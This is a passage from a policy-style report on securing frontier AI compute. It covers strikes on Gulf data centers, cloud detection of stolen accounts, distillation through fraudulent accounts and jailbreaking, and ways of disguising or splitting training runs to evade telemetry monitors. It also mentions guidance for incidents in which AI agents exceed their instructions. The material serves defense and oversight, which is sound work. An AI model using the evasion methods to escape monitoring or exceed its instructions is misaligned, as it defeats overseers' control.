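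The operator should keep the building's control systems on a separate network and make sure staff can run pumps and switches by hand. It also needs to identify every part whose failure would stop the whole site, such as a single transformer that both power lines pass through.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, during the war between Iran, the US and Israel, drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to the company, as quoted in the Associated Press report *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and in some cases water from firefighting caused further damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they attacked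 Amazon because it supported the US military.

AWS later expected repairs to take several months, as The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war* reported. On September 15, it gave up on several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE that it could not restart, according to an AFP report, Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). The company could not restore data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had recovered elsewhere from backups or by copying data that was still accessible.

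The damage in Bahrain ended up wider than AWS first described. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). A second attack could explain the wider damage, but AWS traced the disruption only to March in its September statement.

Cloud companies normally protect customers from the loss of a building by dividing each region into separate zones. Chan reports that AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can travel between them quickly. Separate zones work well against a fire or a local power failure. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand.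 Guards, fences and cameras did not help because they are meant to keep out intruders, and a room built to ICD 705 would have had the same limitation.

### Where to build and where to keep copies

These were general cloud sites, and no frontier developer seems to have reported losing a training run there. But the strikes show that a backup must be out of reach of whatever might destroy the original. A customer with one copy in the lost UAE zone and another in Bahrain would have lost both, even though they were in separate cloud regions. During the attacks, AWS advised customers to recover from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

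Keeping a distant backup conflicts with keeping few copies of the weights. A reasonable compromise is to keep one encrypted backup at a distant site, storing the key at a third site and requiring two people to use the key. A 5-terabyte checkpoint takes a little over an hour to send at 10 gigabits per second. Under an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, it would take 463 days, so a site that follows the SL5 draft would have to send encrypted drives instead. If a drive left once a day, an attack could destroy up to a day's work, or 480,000 chip-hours, plus whatever the site had computed while the last drive was in transit.

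A backup restores only the data, so the developer still needs another 20,000 chips, which may be impossible to rent at short notice. Reserving them in advance is very expensive, so many developers will probably accept a long interruption to training. Public-facing services are easier to protect because they can run in several regions at once, though each region needs its own copy of the weights.

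The SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to fit in one facility. This is a sensible defense against theft, but it increases the danger from physical attack because it puts the whole training run in one place that a missile could hit. Such a facility belongs in a country with strong air defenses and far from likely conflicts. Exposed regions are better suited to serving models that the developer could tolerate losing or that anyone can download.

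Developers can't always build where they want. IAPS expects many data centers to go up outside the West because of limits on energy and permits. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes growing local opposition and moratoriums on construction in parts of the US. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would be harder to hit from the air but would still need power lines and cooling equipment that reach the surface.

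## Recognizing misuse of rented computing power

Defenses against theft don't detect a paying customer who misuses rented chips, because nothing is stolen. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made the founding argument that providers should watch for such customers. It compared cloud providers to banks, which keep records, check who their customers are and stop illicit payments. Few companies can rent out enough hardware to train a frontier model, so a regulator would have only a few providers to work with.

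Heim and colleagues were mainly concerned with large training runs. Misuse also includes cheaper and more common activities, which leave different traces.

| Misuse | Whose account it is | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Running models or mining currency on a stolen account | An innocent customer's | Sudden new machines, users or locations |
| Hiding identity or ownership | A false or front customer's | Payment details, addresses or devices shared between accounts |
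| Training or running a model for a prohibited purpose | Often a real customer's | The size and pattern of the computing |
| Distillation | Often many false customers' | Similar questions from many accounts |

### Stolen accounts

On November 2, 2025, Amazon's monitoring systems detected a campaign that used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency at AWS customers' expense. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* explains that the system combined signals from several sources into one critical alert. Engineers had seen the same techniques in multiple accounts, according to TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials*. The intruders started groups of GPU machines that grew automatically, and they protected the machines from shutdown. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the miners were running within 10 minutes of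 the first access.

Other intruders want to use AI models. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described one who found working credentials in publicly readable storage and took control of 19 identities in the victim's AWS environment. The intruder then ran hosted models on the victim's account, a practice called LLMjacking, and started GPU machines to train a model. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (July 2026) reported a break-in at a server that passed requests to Amazon's hosted models. The intruder used the server only to mine cryptocurrency, but the server also had permission to use the models.

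Spending limits help here, but identity checks don't, because the account belongs to a real customer who has already passed them. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, an intruder who starts 100 GPUs on Friday evening runs up a bill of about $18,000 by Monday morning. An account that has never rented a GPU should need a second confirmation before it can start 100. The provider can also act quickly with little risk of a dispute, since the account's owner wants the machines stopped too.

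### False customers and copied models

The best-documented recent case of customers hiding their identity also involved distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting answers from its Claude models to improve their own. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The networks replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

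| Company | Exchanges | What it collected | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers | Shared payment methods, synchronized timing, and request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

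The campaigns used about 24,000 accounts to produce more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. A programmer could easily send that many requests in a month, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic found the campaigns by grouping accounts that behaved alike, with help in some cases from other companies that had seen the same actors. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

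Repetition alone is weak evidence of distillation. An honest company might send the same instructions tens of thousands of times to summarize its own documents, but it has no reason to spread them over hundreds of accounts under different names.

Anthropic's account warrants some caution because the company competes with the three firms and argues that the campaigns support the export controls it favors. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed covered the accusation. The number of fraudulent accounts is fairly credible, since Anthropic can count them in its own records, but outsiders can't check who was behind them.

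The US government made a similar accusation two months later. On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). It describes "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities, which it calls "principally based in China" (quoted in PBS, 2026). According to the memorandum, the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*) and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

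Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that the office promised to promote information sharing among developers, help them detect distillation and work with them to hold those responsible accountable. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argues that the memorandum needs specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would add a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

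Information sharing seems the most useful of these measures in the short term. The fraudulent accounts were spread across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds, so each company saw only part of the network.

A front company can have real documents, a real office and a working bank account while a hidden owner decides what it does with the chips it rents. It is hard to find public cases that describe both the scale of such a scheme and how the provider uncovered it.

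### Prohibited uses

A customer might secretly train a model that it is required to report, or use a model to attack other people's systems. No cloud provider seems to have published a case of catching a paying customer in a secret frontier training run. This may mean that secret runs are rare, or that providers can't recognize them. The intruder Sysdig described trained, or at least prepared to train, a model, but on a stolen account.

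There is better evidence of companies using a model for purposes its developer would not have allowed. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic could infer this because it served the model and could examine the requests, whereas a provider that rents out whole servers has to judge how they are used without seeing the requests.

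### What the provider can see from outside

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect technical data about customers' work, for billing and maintenance.

| Signal | What it can show | How a customer can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses, devices | Who the customer is, and which accounts belong together | False documents, front companies, proxies |
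| Number of chips and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Splitting the work among providers |
| Power use | Whether the chips are busy, and perhaps with what | Mixing in other work, which slows the job |
| Traffic between servers | Which machines are working on the same job | Changing the training method, usually at a cost |
| Traffic to the outside | Whether the customer is serving users or working with another site | Adding fake traffic, or exchanging data less often |

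The number of chips multiplied by the hours of use is the most reliable of these measures, because the provider needs it to bill the customer. It gives only an upper limit on the size of any single job, since the customer may have left chips idle or run many small jobs instead of one large one.

The provider can't tell from these signals what a model is learning. Training on novels may look just like training on the genetic sequences of viruses. The provider also can't tell whether a customer has run a required safety test or how the customer will use the finished model. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use confidential computing to prove some of these things without revealing their data, but such proofs were not ready for commercial use in 2024.

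Providers also have trouble spotting misuse in small jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) points out that removing the safety training from a model that anyone can download is cheap. Someone could do this with far too little computing power to attract a provider's attention.

### Telling training from other work

Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as serving it. Both require a forward pass, which calculates the model's answer, but training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A customer can spread the extra work over time but can't avoid it.

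Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's routine readings can be used to distinguish training from other work. They recorded nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their program classified runs as training or other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

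The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier against them. They slowed the chips down, imitated cryptocurrency mining and scattered short bursts of training through long stretches of serving. On disguises it had not seen before, the improved classifier was right 92.2% of the time on average. It did worst, at 43–87%, when the evader had studied an earlier version. One such evader ran a copy of the earlier classifier and trained only while the copy did not flag the work. Disguised training on several GPUs was much easier to catch, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. That is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips, but the largest machines in the study had eight.

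These results also depend on accurate readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant cannot alter the host software that collects the readings. On a bare-metal server, the tenant controls that software and could send the provider false numbers.

A sensor outside the server avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use at the end of each step, when the GPU updated the weights.

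They made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The disguises slowed the training by 28–69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but 48–88% under the fourth, which mixed serving with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. A special rule that looked for the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. They designed the rule for this disguise, so it may do worse against a new one.

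In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that readings such as power use would probably not be enough to classify a state's work if the state was trying to hide it. The newer studies give more reason for optimism about ordinary customers, but neither tested anything close to the effort a state could put into hiding its work. Scher and Thiergart saw more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can serve text but cannot exchange the gradients needed for joint training. Like an egress limit, this restricts data transfer, so the provider doesn't need to recognize what the chips are being used for.

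### A training run split among three providers

Until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds, a run of that size needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

Heim and colleagues estimated about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies roughly half as many useful operations per chip. A provider that relied on their figure might overlook a customer who used 30,000 chips efficiently.

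Suppose that the developer splits the run equally among three providers, either at the same time or one after another.

| Arrangement | What each provider sees | Operations at each provider |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 29,000 chips for 100 days | 10^26 |
| Three at the same time | About 9,650 chips for 100 days | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Three in turn | 29,000 chips for about 33 days | 3.3 × 10^25 |

In both split arrangements, each provider's records accurately show a job well below the limit. Researchers call splitting a job this way "compute structuring", after the practice of dividing a bank deposit into smaller ones to avoid triggering a report.

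Seferis and Fist propose that providers share basic records of large jobs with one another or a central body. Each provider would compare a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers with three limits. Jobs that exceed all three limits are classified as training, and those that exceed only some are classified as possible training. The central body would then add together the operations of a customer's jobs if the jobs follow one another or exchange a lot of data. In the example, it would add three jobs of 3.3 × 10^25 operations each and find the full run.

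Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of about 10^24 operations for a single job, which about 290 H100s would reach in 100 days. They also suggest a speed limit low enough that a run staying under it would take at least three years. For a run of 10^26 operations, that limit is the speed of about 2,600 H100s, which many honest customers would exceed. Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs. They support their proposal by reasoning about different scenarios and have not tested it on real providers' records.

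The method also requires all three providers to know that they have the same customer. A developer that rents through three seemingly unrelated front companies would appear as three customers in the shared records, so checking who owns each company matters as much as the arithmetic.

If the three sites train at the same time, the traffic between them may still reveal that they are working together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at sites that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. If each site sent a one-terabyte update that often, it would average about 3.5 gigabits per second and send 3.8 petabytes in 100 days. The provider would see that in its billing records for outgoing data. Synchronizing once a day would reduce the total to 100 terabytes and be much less conspicuous, but nobody seems to have shown that a frontier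 model learns well with such infrequent synchronization.

Better methods of splitting training runs could make those runs harder to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, and calls this the strongest case for scepticism about monitoring large clusters. If the trend continues, frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade.

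Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models has needed about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the limit is just above the current generation, a developer would have to spread the next one across more than ten large providers to hide it. This argument holds only if regulators keep moving the limit, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power.

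Disguising a training run also makes it more expensive. At $3 per chip-hour, the 29,000-chip run costs about $208 million. If the slowdowns that Gargiulo and Kulp measured carried over to frontier training, they would raise this to between $290 million and $680 million. That price might deter a company but not a government.

### From an identity check to an appeal

A provider can respond in stages, whether or not the law requires it to check its customers. The procedure below builds on the one Heim and colleagues outlined in 2024, with more detail on suspension and appeals.

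1. **Identity check.** Before renting out accelerators, the provider verifies the customer's legal name, documents and means of payment. It compares these with other accounts and looks the company up in official registers, because AI can now produce convincing fake documents.
2. **Ownership check.** For a large cluster, the provider finds out who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Banks do this for risky clients and sometimes commission outside investigations.
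3. **Questions above a size threshold.** A customer who wants more than, say, 290 H100s for 100 days states whether it will train or serve models, how much computing it expects to use and whether other providers are involved.
4. **Review.** The provider compares the answers with chip-hours, power use and traffic. If they don't match, a person asks the customer for an explanation before the provider takes any action.
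5. **Suspension.** The provider first blocks additional machines, then slows or pauses the suspicious job. It lets the customer save a checkpoint, so that a mistake costs time but does not destroy the run.
6. **Appeal.** Someone who took no part in the decision hears the customer within a fixed time, perhaps two days, and can restore service.

How quickly a provider should act depends on the kind of misuse. If an account is stolen, the provider should suspend the new machines at once and call the owner afterwards, since cryptocurrency miners can be running within 10 minutes. Pausing 29,000 chips by mistake would waste about $2.1 million a day, so the provider should review a suspected training violation before pausing anything, unless there is immediate danger. For distillation, the company that serves the model can suspend a whole group of linked accounts, but it should offer an appeal because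 the group may include honest customers of the same reseller.

The procedure is weakest where the developer owns the data center, because the developer would then be checking itself. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections in such cases.

### Objections and replies

If customers object to being monitored, the usual reply is that the provider already has the records and doesn't need to read any code or data. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that auditors receive only anonymized usage reports. In one scheme he describes, an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that a chip is busy with undeclared work without revealing anything about that work.

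This reply works for chip counts and hours but is weaker for detailed power measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to reconstruct a model's design and even users' text. A provider that stores such recordings is therefore keeping data a spy would want. It should classify the recordings immediately, then delete them, and should use them only for large jobs that already look suspicious.

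A second worry is competition. Small providers may struggle to pay for investigations that a large cloud company can afford. Some large providers also develop their own models or have invested in companies that do, so their reviewers could learn when a rival is training its next model. Heim and colleagues expect the burden to be limited, because the checks would concentrate on a few customers with very large clusters, and they suggest shared open-source tools for smaller providers. That answers the cost objection fairly well, but to protect rivals' plans, a provider would also have to keep its reviewers separate from its model developers or have an outside body do the reviewing.

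False accusations are a more serious danger than the accuracy figures suggest. Suppose that 1,000 customers say they only serve models, and ten of them are secretly training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole customers, the classifier would flag about 10 guilty customers and 30 innocent ones, so only one flag in four would be correct. Heim and colleagues had already warned that even a 5% error rate might be far too high for reports to a regulator. They propose investigating further when the classifier's result is uncertain. Longer observation should also remove some errors, but not if a legitimate program always looks like training. A flag therefore justifies questioning the customer, but a provider that suspended customers because of a flag alone would mostly suspend innocent ones.

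Finally, customers who dislike the checks can move to a provider in another country. Strict providers would lose business, and the riskiest projects would end up where nobody is watching. Heim and colleagues consider this a real problem for any country that acts alone. They and Belfield suggest making access to advanced chips depend on adequate oversight, so that a lax country could not easily build the clusters these customers want. This could work for frontier training as long as the US and its allies dominate the production of advanced chips, but it would do little against cryptocurrency miners, who can use a stolen account anywhere.

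## Detecting an intrusion and testing the defenses

A cluster can run normally while an intruder uses a stolen account or a compromised BMC. The operator will find out only if the system records what the intruder did and someone looks at the record in time.

### What to record in each zone

Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' requests together with the model's answers, and keeping a history of who used which version of the data and models. They also want operators to watch traffic at the data transfer nodes and communication between programs inside the cluster. A fuller list might look like this:

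| Zone | Records to keep | What they may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Logins, approvals, requests and answers, transfers in and out | Stolen accounts, distillation, data leaving |
| Computing | Programs started, traffic totals between machines, memory errors | Container escapes, Rowhammer attempts, spread to other machines |
| Data storage | Every read, copy and change of weights, checkpoints and datasets | Theft and tampering |
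| Management | New accounts and privileges, BMC logins, firmware versions | A takeover of the management plane |

The operator can't record all the network traffic in the computing zone, because 20,000 accelerators each sending 400 gigabits per second would produce a petabyte every second. It can instead record how much data each machine sends to each other machine. For 2,500 servers, with 100 entries per server per minute and 100 bytes per entry, this takes about 36 gigabytes a day. These totals show when a server has contacted a machine it shares no job with, but not what it sent.

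To protect the records from tampering, each machine should send them immediately to a separate system that allows new entries but blocks edits and deletions for a fixed period, perhaps a year. The people who run that system should have no administrative rights on the cluster. Records of prompts should be locked for a shorter period and available to fewer people, because they contain private conversations.

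Security teams usually search such records with a security information and event management (SIEM) system, and some add software that responds to alerts automatically. The US National Security Agency and other agencies published guidance on both in May 2025. In a rented cluster, the provider holds the management records and the developer holds many of the others, so neither can reconstruct an intrusion alone. The contract should give the developer a continuous copy of the records about its own machines.

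### Events that deserve an immediate alarm

Most records only have to be there when an investigator needs them. A few events are so rare in normal operation, and so dangerous, that someone should look at them within minutes at any hour:

- a bulk read of the weights that doesn't match a serving cluster starting up, a training job reloading a checkpoint or a scheduled backup
- a new management account, or new privileges for an old one
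- a firmware change outside planned maintenance
- outbound traffic from a machine that holds weights to a new destination, or in an unusual amount
- a machine that stops sending records, since an intruder may have switched them off

Each of these events can have an innocent explanation. For example, a technician who replaces a failed part may also change the firmware version. The alarm system can check the event against a list of approved work, as long as the person doing the work cannot add to it.

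### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a site produces 10 million events a day, of which 10 are hostile, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The detector will raise about 10,000 false alerts a day. Even if it catches all 10 hostile events, only about one alert in 1,000 will be real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take more than 800 hours a day.

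One remedy is to raise an alarm only when two different signals agree, such as an unusual login and an unusual read from storage. Another is to let only a few programs read the weights. The operator can then concentrate on the storage that holds them, where far fewer harmless events occur. The table assumes that each signal catches 90% of hostile events, that the second wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that the two are independent. It also assumes that weight storage has 10,000 events a day, two of them hostile.

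| What raises an alert | False alerts per day | Hostile events caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, whole site | 10,000 | 9 of 10 | 0.09% |
| Two signals, whole site | 100 | 8.1 of 10 | 7% |
| One signal, weight storage only | 10 | 1.8 of 2 | 15% |
| Two signals, weight storage only | 0.1 | 1.6 of 2 | 94% |

Real signals are rarely independent. A new engineer working late may trigger both signals, so the second will remove fewer false alerts than the table suggests. Requiring two signals also misses more hostile events. That is usually acceptable because an intrusion involves many events and the operator needs to catch only one early, but a careful intruder will avoid the behavior that triggers the signals.

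Narrowing permitted behavior seems the better choice because it reduces false alerts and makes the attack harder. Events outside weight storage still need some attention, but staff can review them daily instead of being woken at night.

### The order of the response

In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which a developer's own AI agents exceed their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) puts collecting evidence before shutting down the unwanted activity, and checking containment before agents resume work. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and "super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI.) The same order works for a human intruder, with one exception in the first step:

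1. Preserve evidence. Copy the records and save the memory of affected machines before switching them off, because the memory's contents disappear with the power. If data is leaving, block the outbound connection first. A terabyte takes only 13 minutes to leave at 10 gigabits per second, and blocking the connection destroys little evidence.
2. Cut access. Disable the intruder's accounts, end open sessions and isolate the machines, all at the same time if possible. An intruder who loses one account may use another to delete files.
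3. Replace keys from a machine the intruder could not have reached. Begin with the keys that can issue or sign other keys.
4. Decide whether to stop training.
5. Check the weights for tampering. Compare the fingerprint of every stored copy with its signed record, which takes about eight minutes for a terabyte read at 2 gigabytes per second. Then reload the serving clusters from a verified copy.
6. Tell customers what the intruder reached, which of their keys to replace and what is still unknown.

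The fourth step is the most expensive to get wrong. At $3 per chip-hour, stopping 20,000 chips for a day of investigation costs $1.44 million. If training continues and there is a 30% chance that the intruder has already damaged the run, the expected waste is only about $430,000 per day. Suspected damage is therefore a weak reason to stop, as long as the operator keeps the older checkpoints safe. The operator should stop if the intruder may still have access, because they could steal the next checkpoint or destroy the old ones. Stopping everything is usually justified if the intruder is in the management plane, but not if they are confined to a single evaluation machine.

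Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an organization that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may shut down much more than necessary. If an operator's records show which machines the intruder reached, it can keep the rest running.

Early statements to customers are often wrong, as Fireworks' were, but waiting for certainty leaves customers with exposed keys. The agencies' document lists affected parties first, then the government, then the public. Some laws also set reporting deadlines.

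In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, says in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that few organizations are ready for AI failures. It recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. The Foundation for American Innovation wants separate response plans for weight theft, checkpoint poisoning and manipulated training data. It also advises planning for slow recoveries and for intruders who stay hidden for a long time.

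Official guidance is still incomplete. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The remaining work includes updating NIST's general guide to incident response, improving evidence collection, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users each have to do. A developer that rents its cluster should set out these responsibilities in the contract, including who may disconnect a machine outside working hours.

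### Fast patching or stable operation

On October 21, 2026, the NSA urged organizations to install critical patches for PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Four weeks later, the agency's classified internal network, NSANet, went offline. The agency attributed the problem only to "scheduled routine maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after the PHP patching (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Multiple sources also linked the outage to PHP, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

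The network appeared to be working again by November 20, three days after the outage, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) quotes an NSA statement that said the agency's critical capabilities had remained fully operational and credited several layers of redundancy. Outsiders can't check this, and the agency has not explained what went wrong. The outage shows that even an organization with exceptional security expertise can lose a major system to its own maintenance.

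AI has made it harder to choose between patching immediately and testing first, because it finds flaws faster. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. A security executive quoted there says emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. Waiting has also become more dangerous. Google reported that attackers use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, so once a patch is published, they can start trying to exploit machines that lack it.

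An operator can estimate whether patching quickly or waiting is riskier. A rushed patch with a 5% chance of stopping the 20,000-chip cluster for a day has an expected cost of $72,000. If losing the model would cost $1 billion, a week of testing is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than about a 1 in 14,000 chance of theft. Few operators could be confident that the added chance is that low for a flaw in an internet-facing gateway, but they might be for a flaw in a program that only custodians can reach, inside an isolated network.

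Operators should therefore first patch systems that strangers or other tenants can reach, especially if attackers are already using the flaw. Of the 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, 1,363 (about 1.4%) had known attacks. Patching a program deep inside the cluster can often wait until the next checkpoint. While testing an urgent patch, the operator can switch off the affected feature or block the network route to it.

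However quickly operators roll out a patch, they should install it on a few machines first, keep the old version ready to restore, and have a separate way to reach machines that fail to restart. These precautions help less with faults that take months to appear. For example, Microsoft's outage on November 11 came partly from a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer.

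Some experts want to give US federal agencies days instead of weeks to install patches. Many others doubt that shorter deadlines alone would speed up the work, and think they could sometimes slow it down, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). An agency that doesn't know what equipment it has can't meet any patching deadline. WaterISAC's *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting* (2026) describes the NSA's September guide, which lists a network inventory among its first actions, along with patching and phishing-resistant logins.

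Tenants also need warning of their provider's maintenance so that they can save a checkpoint. After the November outages, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the government would ask companies, without pressuring them, to tell customers about coming upgrades (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Tenants can get that notice more reliably through a contract.

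### Cloud flaws that customers never hear about

When ordinary software has a flaw, the vendor has to announce it because customers must install the fix. The announcement usually includes a number from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog. A cloud provider can fix its own service without customers doing anything, so it may never announce the flaw.

The customer may then never learn that its data was exposed, so it has no reason to search its records for an intruder or replace its keys, even if someone used the flaw before the repair. Brackett of the Atlantic Council pointed out in March 2026 that a flaw without a CVE number also cannot enter CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which limits the government's ability to warn the public about it. Any count of exploited flaws is incomplete for the same reason, so it is a poor guide to the safety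 of cloud services.

A provider can also stay vague after an actual incident. Brackett cites Oracle's communications about a 2025 incident as an example of how companies can avoid acknowledging one when no rule requires it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated the 2023 compromise of Microsoft's hosted email, had recommended fuller disclosure of cloud flaws. The government dissolved the board in early 2025.

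Bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, only partly fill the gap. Google's cloud program paid about $3.6 million in a year, but such programs are voluntary, and no rule requires providers to publish the results. Each provider also runs its own program, and when a researcher finds a flaw in one cloud, nobody systematically checks whether other clouds have it too, although clouds often share open-source components. Volunteers and companies maintain a public database of known cloud flaws, but they cannot make providers contribute.

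Providers could fairly argue for grouping minor flaws and warning other providers before publishing, because announcing every small repair would bury the important ones and give attackers ideas to try elsewhere. But this doesn't justify withholding a flaw from a customer whose data it exposed. Brackett wants the US government to organize the sharing of data on cloud flaws and to restore the review board with the power to demand evidence. Until then, customers can require private notice in their contracts, including the dates of exposure and what the provider's records show about use of the flaw.

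### What common standards leave out

Many buyers rely on certificates instead of investigating a provider themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used security standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. It considers many of their controls essential, but their assumptions about where traffic flows, where defenders can inspect it and what counts as critical data no longer fit.

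The standards also lack common terms for events such as weight theft and checkpoint manipulation, so two auditors using the same standard could disagree about whether it requires a plan for either. Developers have to either treat a training cluster like an ordinary data center or invent their own controls, which outsiders have no established way to assess.

The gaps affect the standards differently because each certifies something different:

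| Standard | What a favorable assessment shows | What a buyer of AI computing should add |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | The assessed system has the chosen controls from a detailed US government catalog | Specific protection for weights and checkpoints, and substitutes for controls that accelerator networks cannot support |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company has a working process for managing security risks, within a stated scope | Proof that the scope covers the cluster and its management plane, and that the company considered theft by a state |
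| SOC 2 | An outside accountant examined the controls that the company described, on one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2) | Tests of firmware, BMCs and access to weights, which the description may omit |

The foundation also examined NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, AI Risk Management Framework and rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information (SP 800-171), as well as the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. The two frameworks help a company organize its work but set few specific technical tests. SP 800-171 focuses on confidentiality, so it is a weak basis for judging defenses against sabotage.

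The Cloud Security Alliance's AI list is closer to the subject. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a community site's analysis, estimates that SP 800-53 covers an average of 74.4% of each of the list's 243 clauses, but covers only 37 clauses fully or nearly so. The percentages are judgments, and an overlap between two lists doesn't prove that either would stop a thief. But they support the foundation's advice to start from SP 800-53 and document each control that doesn't fit an AI cluster and what replaces it. That is quicker than waiting for a new standard, and an auditor can check the result.

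### From certificates to staged theft

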